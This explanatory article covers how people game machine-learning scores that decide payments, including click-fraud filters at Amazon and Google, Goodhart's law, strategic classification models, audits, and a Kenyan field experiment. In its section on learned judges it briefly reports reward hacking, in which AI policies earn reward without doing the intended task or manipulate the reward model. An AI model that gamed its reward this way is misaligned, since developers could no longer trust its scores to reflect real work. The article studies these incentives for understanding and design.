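# What happens when money is settled by a machine learning score

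## How a model's score comes to settle a payment

Many payments now depend on a number produced by a formula or statistical model. Advertisers pay for clicks that an automated filter accepts as real. Banks lend to people whose credit scores clear a threshold, governments pay health insurers according to the costs a regression predicts, and some insurance contracts pay out when a weather index crosses a set value. In each case, the model or formula is the scorer, and the people and firms that stand to gain from a high score are the participants. Some participants engage in gaming, which means looking for ways to raise the score without raising the quality it stands for. AI developers have a similar problem because they train new models partly by rewarding them with scores from other models.

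### One click, from the mouse to the invoice

Sellers who advertise on Amazon can pay for each click on an ad. Some clicks come from software run by people who may want to raise a listing in the search rankings or use up a rival's advertising budget. *Real-Time Detection of Robotic Traffic in Online Advertising* (Muralidhar, Chitlangia et al., 2023) describes the neural network that Amazon began using in 2021 to avoid charging sellers for these clicks. The network handles tens of millions of clicks a day, according to *Behind the paper*, Amazon's interview with Muralidhar.

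When a click arrives, the system turns it into features, the measurable facts the model uses: how many clicks the user has made in the past seconds and hours, how many users share the same internet address, the hour and day of the week, and whether the user has logged in. The network combines these into one number between 0 and 1, which Amazon treats as the probability that a robot made the click. The seller pays for the click only if this number is below a cut-off. Scoring takes under five milliseconds for all but about one click in a thousand.

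It is much harder to establish whether the verdict was right, because Amazon's engineers cannot confidently label a given click as human or robotic. They use purchases as a stand-in for the true label. For training, they label as human every click that led to a purchase, plus the clicks of customers who have bought recently, buy often and spend a lot. They label everything else as robotic. This crude method mislabels many real shoppers as robots, because plenty of people click on an ad and buy nothing, so the team has to choose a cut-off that compensates. The team also uses purchases to check the filter afterwards, by measuring the share of purchasing clicks that it threw out. That check works only while robots rarely buy things. Muralidhar and colleagues acknowledge that some do, but say they are too few to change the figure much.

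The cut-off determines how the cost of mistakes is split between Amazon and its advertisers. If the filter wrongly rejects a share *r* of human clicks, Amazon loses at most *r*/(1 − *r*) times the revenue it collects, assuming that every ad space has a willing buyer. At *r* = 1%, the loss is at most about 1.01% of revenue. Muralidhar and colleagues call *r* the false-positive rate because their model looks for robots. For tracing where the money goes, a more useful false-positive rate is the share of bad cases that a scorer accepts as good, which here means the share of robot clicks that advertisers end up paying for. Amazon has no direct measure of this second rate. A single cut-off let robots through on desktop computers and rejected too many real clicks in the mobile app, so the team now sets a separate cut-off for each combination of device and ad position, within one overall budget for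 wrongly rejected clicks.

Amazon refits the model every day because robots' behavior changes, according to the company's *Invalidating robotic ad clicks in real time*. If the purchase records for some hour are missing, the model learns to treat that hour as having no human shoppers and rejects far too many clicks made then. The engineers therefore check the data before each refit, and they can return to an older model and rescore the traffic.

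Google settles the same kind of payment in a different order. According to its *Description of Methodology*, a server records the click and sends the browser to the advertiser's site, and the filters mostly check the logs afterwards. Whoever clicked gets no sign that anything looked wrong. Advertisers do not pay for invalid clicks that Google catches before the end of the billing month. For those it finds later, Google's *About invalid traffic* promises a credit where "appropriate and possible".

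The same general steps apply outside advertising. The system extracts features from an input, which is a record of behaviour or of the world. The scorer turns the features into a score, a cut-off or a payment schedule turns the score into money, and later someone may compare the result with the ground truth. A cut-off triggers the whole payment at one value, so a small increase in score gains a lot for a participant just below it and nothing for one far below. A payment schedule ties the amount to the score, so every extra point earns something. The ground truth may arrive within days, as a purchase does, or years later, when a borrower finishes repaying, or never. An audit partly fills that gap by checking a scored case against evidence that the scorer did not use.

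### Five kinds of scorer

Click filters range from hand-written rules to neural networks. Tuzhilin's 2006 expert assessment, *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, found that Google relied mostly on simple rules and used classifiers learned from past clicks only in a couple of minor cases. One hand-written rule concerned double clicks. Google charged advertisers for both clicks until March 2005, when it changed the rule to stop charging for the second, which noticeably reduced its revenue. Google has since said that it has more than 200 filters, and Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, reports that language models now help to examine apps, web pages and ad placements. Whichever technique a filter uses, its output confirms or cancels a charge.

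Automated essay graders are learned scorers. Developers fit a model to essays that human raters have already marked, and the model predicts the mark a rater would give a new one. A grade may count towards a university place or a professional licence, but it rarely determines a payment directly. Studies of essay graders are therefore good evidence of how easily a writer can fool a scorer, but much weaker evidence of how hard people try when money depends on the score.

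A credit score comes from a model, often a fairly simple regression, fit to the repayment records of past borrowers. Lenders usually combine the score with income and other information to decide whether to approve an application and what interest rate to charge, so it affects the movement of money indirectly. The money is also a loan, so lenders get the ground truth without a separate investigation, when borrowers repay or default.

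Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Officials estimate the weights by regression on past medical spending and multiply the payment by the resulting score, so an insurer can work out in advance how much an extra diagnosis will add. Colombia's poverty index turned a household's survey answers into a score, and a cut-off determined eligibility for social benefits. Statisticians derived the index's weights from data, but the formula stayed in place for years, and it hardly counts as machine learning.

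The weather indices used in parametric insurance involve almost no machine learning. The insurer pays when a measured index, such as a season's rainfall at a named station, crosses a trigger value, and nobody visits the farm to assess the actual loss. Insurers study past weather to choose the trigger, but the contract then fixes the formula, and the insurer may pay on the basis of a single reading.

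### Four responses to a score

A website owner who shows Google's ads earns a share of what advertisers pay per click. The honest way to earn more is to improve the site. Better pages bring more interested visitors, who click because they want what the ad offers, so the score and the ground truth rise together. Tuzhilin puts valuable content first among the ways a site can raise its advertising income.

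The owner could also easily move the ads next to the navigation buttons, where visitors click them by accident. The visitors and their clicks are real, but the advertiser gets nothing for the money, and Google names this placement as a source of invalid traffic.

Exploiting the scorer's errors takes more knowledge, because a person first has to work out what the scorer gets wrong. Tuzhilin describes users who put a product into a shopping cart without intending to buy it, to confuse a detection system that might treat a full cart as a sign of interest.

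Input tampering falsifies the data that feeds the scorer, or tampers with the sensor that supplies it, without changing the scorer itself. In clickjacking, a page places an invisible ad under something the visitor wants to press. The log then contains a click on an ad the visitor never saw, so even a filter that works as designed is processing a false record.

These responses need different remedies. Accidental clicks call for rules about layout, or for features that are harder to fake. Retraining may fix a known error in the scorer, but retraining on a falsified log can teach the model the falsehood, so that problem calls for a better-protected sensor or an audit. Some cases involve more than one problem. A robot that copies a person's clicking rhythm both supplies false evidence about who is clicking and exploits a blind spot in the filter. A log also does not record intent, so a shopper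 who comes back ten seconds later for another look at an ad leaves much the same trace as a rival who wants to run up the bill.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, he remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to cases where people optimize a useful metric so far that optimizing it further achieves nothing or does harm. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace that wording to Keith Hoskin and credit Marilyn Strathern with making it famous.

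Goodhart's law is too strong as a general statement. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is an error. They then ask what happens to *G* among the cases where *M* exceeds a cut-off *m*, as *m* rises. Sometimes the measure stays informative and the goal climbs to its maximum, so the law does not apply. In the benign case, the measure gradually stops distinguishing the top cases, but the goal keeps climbing. In the weak form of the law, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

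Which of these occurs depends largely on how often extreme errors happen. Suppose that goal and error both follow a normal distribution and are independent, with variances *a* and *b*. For a high cut-off, the average goal among the accepted cases is then roughly

*E*[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *a*/(*a* + *b*) × *m*.

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, raising the cut-off by one point adds about three quarters of a point of real quality. Over the same range, the correlation between score and quality among the accepted cases shrinks towards zero, in proportion to 1/*m*. A lender would find the score less and less useful for ranking approved borrowers, even as those borrowers kept getting better. A falling correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that a payment scheme has failed.

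*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but a potentially harmful one when their tails are heavy, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go together with low quality. There the average goal falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now stands for how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. At *b* = 3, doubling the cut-off cuts the average quality of the accepted cases to a quarter. Thinner tails make the fall steeper in this example, which is counterintuitive and results from the particular way the example ties error to goal.

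Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that their mathematics assumes nobody is trying to cheat. The errors have a fixed distribution, and a higher cut-off only selects among them. Once payment depends on a score, participants can deliberately create errors at some cost, and formal models of gaming start from that cost. The results above are better read as a baseline for the effect of selection before anyone responds to the incentive.

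### Learned judges

In AI training, reward takes the place of money. The model being trained is called the policy, and a learned judge is another model that scores its outputs. The judge may be a reward model, which developers fit to human judgements about which outputs are better, or a general language model instructed to grade. Training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking is gaming by a policy, which means that the policy earns reward without doing the intended task.

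*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper separately discusses policies that actively manipulate the reward model. It considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and warned that its findings might not hold once models could.

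People usually have some time before a score matters to them, but a policy is trained to improve its score from the first step. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) bases this point on the definition of machine learning as improving performance on a chosen measure.

### Speed, and whether a defence held

To compare borrowers, insurers and language models, we need a common measure of how fast gaming appears. Here, that measure is the time, or the number of rewarded attempts, from the first incentive to the first recorded gaming. The two units can give very different impressions of speed, because a borrower may apply for credit a few times a year while a click robot can make thousands of attempts in an hour.

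A participant who tries to game a score learns little without seeing some result. This is why Google gives a suspected robot no sign that a filter has flagged it, and why, as Tuzhilin found, advertisers could see daily totals of invalid clicks but not the verdict on any single click. But this secrecy also prevents advertisers from checking their bills. Records show when somebody noticed the gaming, which may have begun long before.

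The other test is whether a defence held, meaning that gaming fell and did not return by another route. Company figures tend to cover only the fall. Bjorke reports a 40% reduction in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad serving, based on Google's internal data from December 2023 to October 2024. That is a large drop in one type of gaming over less than a year, but it does not show whether the same operators moved on to something else. A drop in clicks rejected by a filter would be even weaker evidence. It could mean that the robots have gone away or that the filter no longer recognises them, and finding out which requires an audit.

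## Theory: what models of strategic behaviour predict

Economists and computer scientists have modelled gaming by assigning a cost to each change a participant could make and working out which changes are worth the cost. Most of these models use a simple scorer, usually a linear formula or a cut-off applied to one. The score either sets the payment or decides who gets it.

### A published rule and the price of beating it

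*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. A designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, then a participant reads the rule and may alter their features before the designer applies it. Altering them lowers the participant's payoff by an amount both sides know. Acceptance is worth +1 to the participant and rejection −1, so a participant who would be rejected will alter their features only if that gets them accepted and lowers their payoff by less than 2. The designer wants decisions that match the ground truth, which depends on the original features. Changing features never makes a participant better qualified in this model, so every change is gaming.

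The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. Suppose the school wants children whose homes would have more than 100 books without the rule, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. If the school sets the cut-off at 100, every family with more than 60 books will get in, buying more if necessary. If it sets the cut-off at 140, only families with more than 100 will do so. The school then gets the pupils it wanted, but a family that owns 110 books has to buy 30 that it will never read.

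Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the cut-off in this way is close to the best a designer can do when costs are "separable". Under separable costs, each set of features has its own cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference, or nothing if the new set has a lower cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises this assumption as unrealistic, because it makes moving in at least one direction between any two sets of features free. With more general costs, even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for large problems.

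The school's trick also has a more practical weakness, because it depends on every family facing the same prices and valuing a place equally. If some parents can borrow books for free, a cut-off of 140 books admits their children regardless of merit and shuts out a family with 120 books and no spare money. Such differences between participants cause most of the harm in the models that follow.

### How far behaviour moves

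A payment often rises smoothly with the score instead of switching on at a cut-off. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, analyse the linear version, in which a participant receives

α + β′x.

Here x lists the participant's measured behaviours, β lists the weight on each, and α is a fixed amount. The term β′x is the weighted sum of the behaviours. The participant's natural behaviour, without any incentive, is x₀. Moving away from it costs ½(x − x₀)′C(x − x₀), where C is a matrix of costs. For a single behaviour this is ½c(x − x₀)², so small changes cost very little and each further step costs more than the last.

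With one behaviour, the participant chooses x to maximize

α + βx − ½c(x − x₀)².

One more unit of x earns β and costs c(x − x₀). It pays to continue until the two are equal, which happens at x = x₀ + β/c. With several behaviours the same step gives β = C(x − x₀), and therefore

x = x₀ + C⁻¹β.

If faking one behaviour does not affect the cost of faking another, people shift each behaviour by its weight divided by its cost. Among equally weighted behaviours, the one with the lowest cost therefore shifts most. The fixed amount α has no effect on behaviour, because people receive it whatever they do.

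For a single behaviour, gaming raises the payment by β²/c and costs the participant half that amount. If c were the same for everyone, the designer could restore the right payments by subtracting β²/c from α. But when c varies, equally deserving people receive different payments, and the designer cannot tell whether a high x reflects merit or a low cost of gaming.

### A simulation in which retraining fails

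Björkegren and colleagues simulate 10,000 people with three measured behaviours to show how bad this can get. The correct payment depends almost entirely on the first behaviour, which costs the least to fake. Faking the second costs twice as much, and faking the third four times as much, as faking the first. A random half of the people can fake any behaviour at a tenth of the cost to the others.

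| Rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Squared loss on training data | Squared loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

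The rise in loss from 0.25 to 4,198 follows from the formula for the shift. Under ordinary regression, a person with high costs raises the first behaviour by about 3 units and collects about 9 more than they should. A person with low costs raises it by about 30 units and collects about 91 too much. The squares of those two errors average roughly 4,150, which is nearly all of the loss.

The designer then refits the regression to the behaviour people showed under the first rule. In those data the first behaviour mostly reflects who can fake it easily, so the regression drops it and relies on the other two. People then fake those two instead, so the first becomes a clean signal again and the next regression puts the weight back on it. After a thousand rounds the rules are still alternating, and the worse one has a loss of about 8,401. A designer who looked only at the training data would have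 seen a small loss every time.

The rule in the last row minimizes the loss on people's behaviour under the rule, x₀ + C⁻¹β, instead of their behaviour before it. Its weights are much smaller than those of the ordinary regression, and its fixed amount is about 1.1 lower, which offsets what the average person gains by faking. On the original honest data it does almost 30 times worse than ordinary regression, so anyone choosing between the two on past records would wrongly pick ordinary regression.

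Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate a case where gaming does a lot of harm, and they gave the designer the true distribution of costs. They note that retraining sometimes converges, and that pooling data from earlier rounds can dampen the swings. Shrinking all the weights with a standard technique helps less. In another of their simulations, LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights, dropped the behaviour that was hard to fake before the one that was easy to fake, because the easy one predicted better in data without gaming.

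### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues work out when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. This happens, for example, when people game a score, or when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely.

A rule is stable, in their terms, if refitting it to the data that it produces returns the same rule. Whether retraining reaches such a rule depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as a rule moves away from the best fit. The smoothness constant, which Perdomo and colleagues write as β and which is *L* here to avoid confusion with the weights, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. They prove that one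 round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most ε*L*/γ. If that number is below 1, or equivalently if

ε < γ/*L*,

the rules close in on a single stable rule. At a value of one half, the remaining distance at least halves each time, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it is left.

If ε reaches γ/*L*, retraining can fail. In the simulation with three behaviours, one extra unit of weight moves the first behaviour by 10 units for anyone who can fake it easily, so the theorem does not cover this case. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that updating the rule in small steps can also fail once ε reaches γ/*L*.

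Perdomo and colleagues tested this on a credit-scoring dataset of 18,357 people. The default records were real, but the gaming was simulated. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change.

Cut-offs cause particular trouble because a tiny change in the rule can move many people at once. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the rule is a single predicted number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining therefore alternates between predicting 1 and 0, with the maximum squared loss of 1 each time. A fixed prediction of ½ would have a loss of only ¼, but retraining would move it to 0, because the outcome at ½ is always 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative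 Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in outcomes are common in practice wherever decision-makers apply a cut-off to a prediction.

Retraining can also converge to a bad rule. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable rules lie close to the best one when the data respond only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where ε is between γ/(2*L*) and γ/*L*, so retraining reliably converges, and the rule it reaches has the highest loss of all.

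### Why it pays to underuse the data

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain why a designer should put less weight on observed behaviour than the stable rule does. In their model, observed behaviour equals natural behaviour plus gaming, which is proportional to the weight in the payment rule and to the participant's own gaming ability. The designer wants each payment to match natural behaviour, but a larger weight increases the gaming in observed behaviour.

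They illustrate the result with three weights. A designer who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1. Repeated refitting might settle at 0.7, where a regression on the resulting data gives 0.7 again. The best weight is even lower, perhaps 0.6.

The simplest case of their model shows what is at stake. Let natural behaviour have a variance of 1, let gaming ability be unrelated to it, and write *k* for the variance of gaming ability (scaled by how easy the data are to fake in general). With weight β, the average squared error is then

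(1 − β)² + *k*β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from gaming. A stable weight of 0.7 corresponds to *k* ≈ 0.87. The error is then about 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Ignoring the data and paying everyone the same would give an error of 1, so the naive rule, with its weight of 1, is barely better. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7, and lowering it further to 0.6 adds a little more.

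That last step is hard to keep to. With the weight at 0.6 people game less, so the data become more informative, and a new regression gives a weight of about 0.75. An analyst who adopts that weight brings the gaming back. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about their own rule, noting that standard regression on the data it generates may produce a different rule. Competition makes the lower weight harder still to maintain, because a bank that deliberately uses credit data less than the data justify puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the stable weight as a forecast of what competing lenders will do, and the lower one as a weight that might require regulation or collusion.

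Whether an easily faked feature should get a lower weight depends on who finds it easier to change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues find that their method tends to raise the weight if those are the people who should receive more, because the change itself then reveals something about them, and to lower it if they are the people who should receive less.

### Secrecy and randomised rules

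Many designers would rather hide the rule than weaken it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, calls the combination of secrecy and periodic retraining "the industry approach". Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them by watching who gets accepted.

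Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show that hiding the rule can even increase the designer's errors. In their model people cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as applicants do when universities publish last year's admission cut-offs. They respond to an average of past rules, in which each rule has a fraction γ of the weight of the next one (this γ is unrelated to curvature). In the worst case the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different original records that people could have altered to look like the same one. Someone with an outdated idea of the rule may change their record even when they gain nothing by it, and the designer then learns little from the record about who they really are.

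These are worst-case results that compare an unseen rule with a published one that people follow exactly. They also assume that people can see every past rule, whereas Google's click filters give a suspected robot much less information. Secrecy had some value in Björkegren and colleagues' field experiment in Kenya, where disclosing an ordinary rule made it less accurate. The theory gives good reason to doubt secrecy as a permanent defence, but it does not show that publishing a weak rule is harmless.

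Randomising is another way to make a rule harder to exploit. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, consider a designer who draws a rule at random for each case. The designer does better by revealing the draw before the participant responds than by hiding it, because revealing it helps the designer learn. Their algorithm occasionally draws a rule that accepts everyone. A participant who knows this rule has been drawn has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees an unaltered record and, later, the true outcome. If the draw stayed hidden, the participant would game the rule as usual.

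With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 cases, the algorithm would accept everyone in about 2.6% of cases, including some people who should not be paid. Randomising also cannot beat the known lower limit on mistakes for non-random rules once the number of cases exceeds *d*Δ², where *d* measures the complexity of the set of candidate rules and Δ is the largest number of alternative records that any one participant could reach. For *d* = 10 and Δ = 20, that happens after 4,000 cases, which a large click filter would process in seconds. The result also assumes that the designer learns the true outcome of every case and knows every change that participants can make.

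### Audits and the gain from faking

In all of these models the designer can only change the rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also lets the designer check for faked features. The designer chooses a linear rule, a probability of detecting a fake for each feature that people can fake, and a penalty for being caught. People know all three before they act.

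Write *p* for the probability of detection and *D* for what a participant saves by faking instead of taking the best alternative. The loss from being caught, Λ, includes the acceptance that the participant was about to receive as well as any penalty on top. Gaming on a feature stops when

*p* × Λ ≥ *D*.

The running example is a lender who looks at income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can raise or fake their income, earn the credential but not forge it, and fake the asset figure but not improve it. The applicant is one point short of approval, and each feature has a weight of one. Approval is worth 1, rejection 0 and being caught −1, so an applicant who is caught instead of approved loses 2. Of the honest options, earning the credential reduces the applicant's payoff least, by 0.6.

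| Route to approval | Cost without audits | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake the income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake the assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% detection the applicant fakes the asset figure, because faking costs 0.3, half as much as the honest route. At 40% the applicant earns the credential instead, but under the condition this lender needs less. Before any penalty, faking the assets saves 0.4 compared with the honest route, so 20% detection would be enough to deter it, and 15% would be enough to deter faking the income. An applicant with no honest route would compare faking with rejection. Faking the assets is then worth 0.8, so preventing it takes the full 40%, and the applicant drops out instead of improving.

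The lender also has to be prepared to inspect both features. If it checked only the asset figure, the applicant would fake the income for 0.3 and never face an audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing where to inspect becomes NP-hard when the number of inspections is capped and people have different but overlapping sets of ways to fake. The problem is hard because checking one way of faking achieves little while another stays open.

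Audits can let the designer keep a feature that would otherwise have to be discarded. Self-reported assets are informative when people report them honestly, but the designer's only remedies for misreporting in the earlier models are to give assets less weight or drop them, which hurts honest applicants with real savings. Audits add most when a feature predicts well, is easy to fake and has a natural maximum. Without a maximum, the designer can sometimes raise the cut-off higher than fakers are willing to go, as the school did with its 140 books.

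Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add that audits also lead to accusations against honest people. In the simplest version of their model, more auditing helps until there is just enough to deter gaming. Beyond that point no fakers are left to deter, so more auditing can only add wrongful accusations. If auditing becomes heavy enough, qualified people stop applying.

A detection rate of 20% with a loss of 2 deters as much as a rate of 4% with a loss of 10. The second combination costs less for a firm that does not bear the harm done to people it wrongly accuses, so the firm will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties. A planner who counts that harm would choose more frequent checks and milder penalties.

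In these models, the best audit often leaves some gaming in place. If the designer has to use one detection rate for everybody, that rate deters the people with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may cost more than it saves. Some remaining gaming is therefore poor evidence that an audit has failed. It would be more worrying if people had switched from gaming the audited feature to gaming one that nobody checks.

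### Known costs, perfect responses and no clock

In most of these models, the designer knows what gaming costs. Real designers have to estimate it, and the rule they set one year can change the cost by the next, making their estimate out of date. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

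A rough estimate of the cost of gaming may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that they deliberately got partly wrong and amounts of gaming above and below what their model predicted. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They simulated the spammers' reactions, though, so the test is better evidence of how well the method tolerates wrong numbers than of how spammers behave.

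The models also assume that participants understand the rule, compare every option and choose the best. Real people may overlook an easy trick or waste effort on one that does not work, in which case the models overstate the harm. People may also find a trick that the designer never listed as possible. Leaving out such a trick is the more serious error, because a rule built to anticipate known kinds of gaming offers no particular protection against a new one.

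The models are of little use for predicting how long any of this takes. When they include learning, the designer is usually the one who learns. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), for example, the designer does not know participants' preferences at first and improves the rule over many rounds, while each participant makes the best response immediately. Perdomo and colleagues count the rounds of retraining needed to approach a stable rule, but a round has no fixed length. Ten rounds would take ten days for Amazon's click model, which the company refits daily, and ten years for a formula that officials revise once a year. Both figures assume that participants finish adapting before each refit.

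Shao and colleagues come closest to a measure of speed with their memory parameter γ, which describes how long people keep responding to old rules. They take γ as given rather than estimating it from data. In the other models, by assumption, people start gaming as soon as the incentive appears.

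## A field experiment: paying phone users in Kenya by a learned score

In Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues measured the cost of faking each behaviour, which most models of gaming just assume. They paid smartphone owners based on their phone use, first to find out how readily people would change a habit for money, and then to see how a learned rule performed once people could read it. EconPapers lists the resulting article in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*.

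The scorer was a very simple learned model, a linear regression fit to phone records. Its output set the payment directly, with no lending officer in between. The payment rose steadily with the score up to a maximum, and there was no cut-off.

### A loan app that made no loans

Lenders in Kenya offer small "digital credit" loans through phone apps. The apps collect data on how applicants use their phones, and a model turns the data into a credit score. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

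Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app called Smart Sensing that gave away small sums. They worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app ran in the background and turned their calls, texts, app use, battery levels and movements into more than 1,000 features.

Every Wednesday at noon, participants got a notification that a new challenge was ready. They had to accept the challenge before seeing what it was, which stopped them from picking only the lucrative ones. They then had until 1 p.m. the following Tuesday to earn money, and Busara paid them by mobile money the next day. From late October 2019, a challenge could pay up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $10.

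The team assigned the challenges at random. In control weeks participants received a flat payment and did not have to do anything. In other weeks they earned money for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. These weeks supplied the training data.

From November 2019 to January 2020, learned rules determined participants' payments. A typical message offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married, good with technology or above average on an intelligence test. The experiment varied both the rule and how much participants knew about it. The standard rule came from LASSO, which assumes that people will not change their behaviour, while the robust rule accounted for gaming by using measurements of how hard each behaviour was to change. Some participants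 saw the formula and an earnings calculator, while others were told only which trait the app was guessing. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that the formula would fit on a cheap phone's screen.

The researchers already knew each participant's true traits from a survey at enrolment or from the participant's first week in the study. Making more calls in December did not raise anyone's income, so any change in behaviour that raised the score was gaming. The researchers could also calculate what each person should have been paid. The correct payment was 1,000 shillings or nothing for a yes-or-no trait, while for income it rose in proportion and reached 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile.

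### The cost of faking a habit

To estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, Björkegren and colleagues randomly varied the payment for it and measured how much more of it people did. In their model, a payment of *b* cents per action produces *b*/*c* extra actions a week, so they only needed to estimate *c* for each behaviour. One shilling was worth about one US cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* (cents per action²) | Extra actions per week at 1 shilling each |
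|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were by far the easiest to fake. Incoming calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones because they require someone else's help, though some participants may have gotten that help. Paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, possibly because they were asking friends to call them.

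Complex patterns were much harder to change. The estimated cost is about 28 for making the number of texts sent vary a lot between weekdays, and about 19,800 for adding a second to the average length of evening calls. These figures are not directly comparable with the cost of one text, because a person can raise an average only by changing many calls. The estimation method also raises the estimates when the data are weak. The highest estimate, 184 billion for spending time within half a kilometre of the research centre, is better read as a sign that people did not measurably respond than as a literal cost.

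Even the lower figures are rough. In a direct regression, each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. A standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated with different people, and the range within two standard errors of the estimate covers the true value about 95% of the time. For texts alone, that range includes zero. The evidence is much stronger for the rewarded behaviours taken together. If nobody had reacted, the chance of seeing differences this large would be below one in 1,000.

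People also differed in how easily they could fake their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of this gap, since users who called themselves skilled had an advantage of only 9%. In the theoretical models, differences like these cause most of the harm from faking.

A field experiment is an expensive way to learn these costs, so the team also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyan phone users would respond to payments. Thirteen were experts and the rest were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Among seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules, the measured costs differ by a factor of about 100, while the costs implied by the survey differ by a factor of about 1.5. The calculation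 may have narrowed that spread, because it assigns a very high cost to any behaviour that a respondent expected not to change. In simulations, a rule built on the survey's costs recovered most of the robust rule's benefit for income but did not help for intelligence.

### A formula that participants could read

One disclosed formula started at 200 shillings. It subtracted 1 shilling for every 10 texts a participant sent, subtracted another for every 10 texts sent or received between 6 and 10 p.m., and added 5 shillings for every 10 calls made. Apart from rounding, these are the weights of the robust rule for income.

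A participant might normally make 40 calls a week, send 60 texts, 20 of them in the evening, and receive another 20 texts in the evening. The formula would pay her 200 − 6 − 4 + 20 = 210 shillings. If she moved her own messages to WhatsApp, she would gain 8 shillings. If she also made 20 extra short calls on each of six days, she would gain another 60 and end the week with 278 shillings, less the cost of the calls, although her income had not changed. To reach the maximum of 1,000 shillings, she would need about 1,600 calls.

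One Mechanical Turk worker in the survey described a better way to game a hypothetical scheme that paid by the second. If the reward per minute was higher than the price of the call, the worker would call a friend and leave the line open all day.

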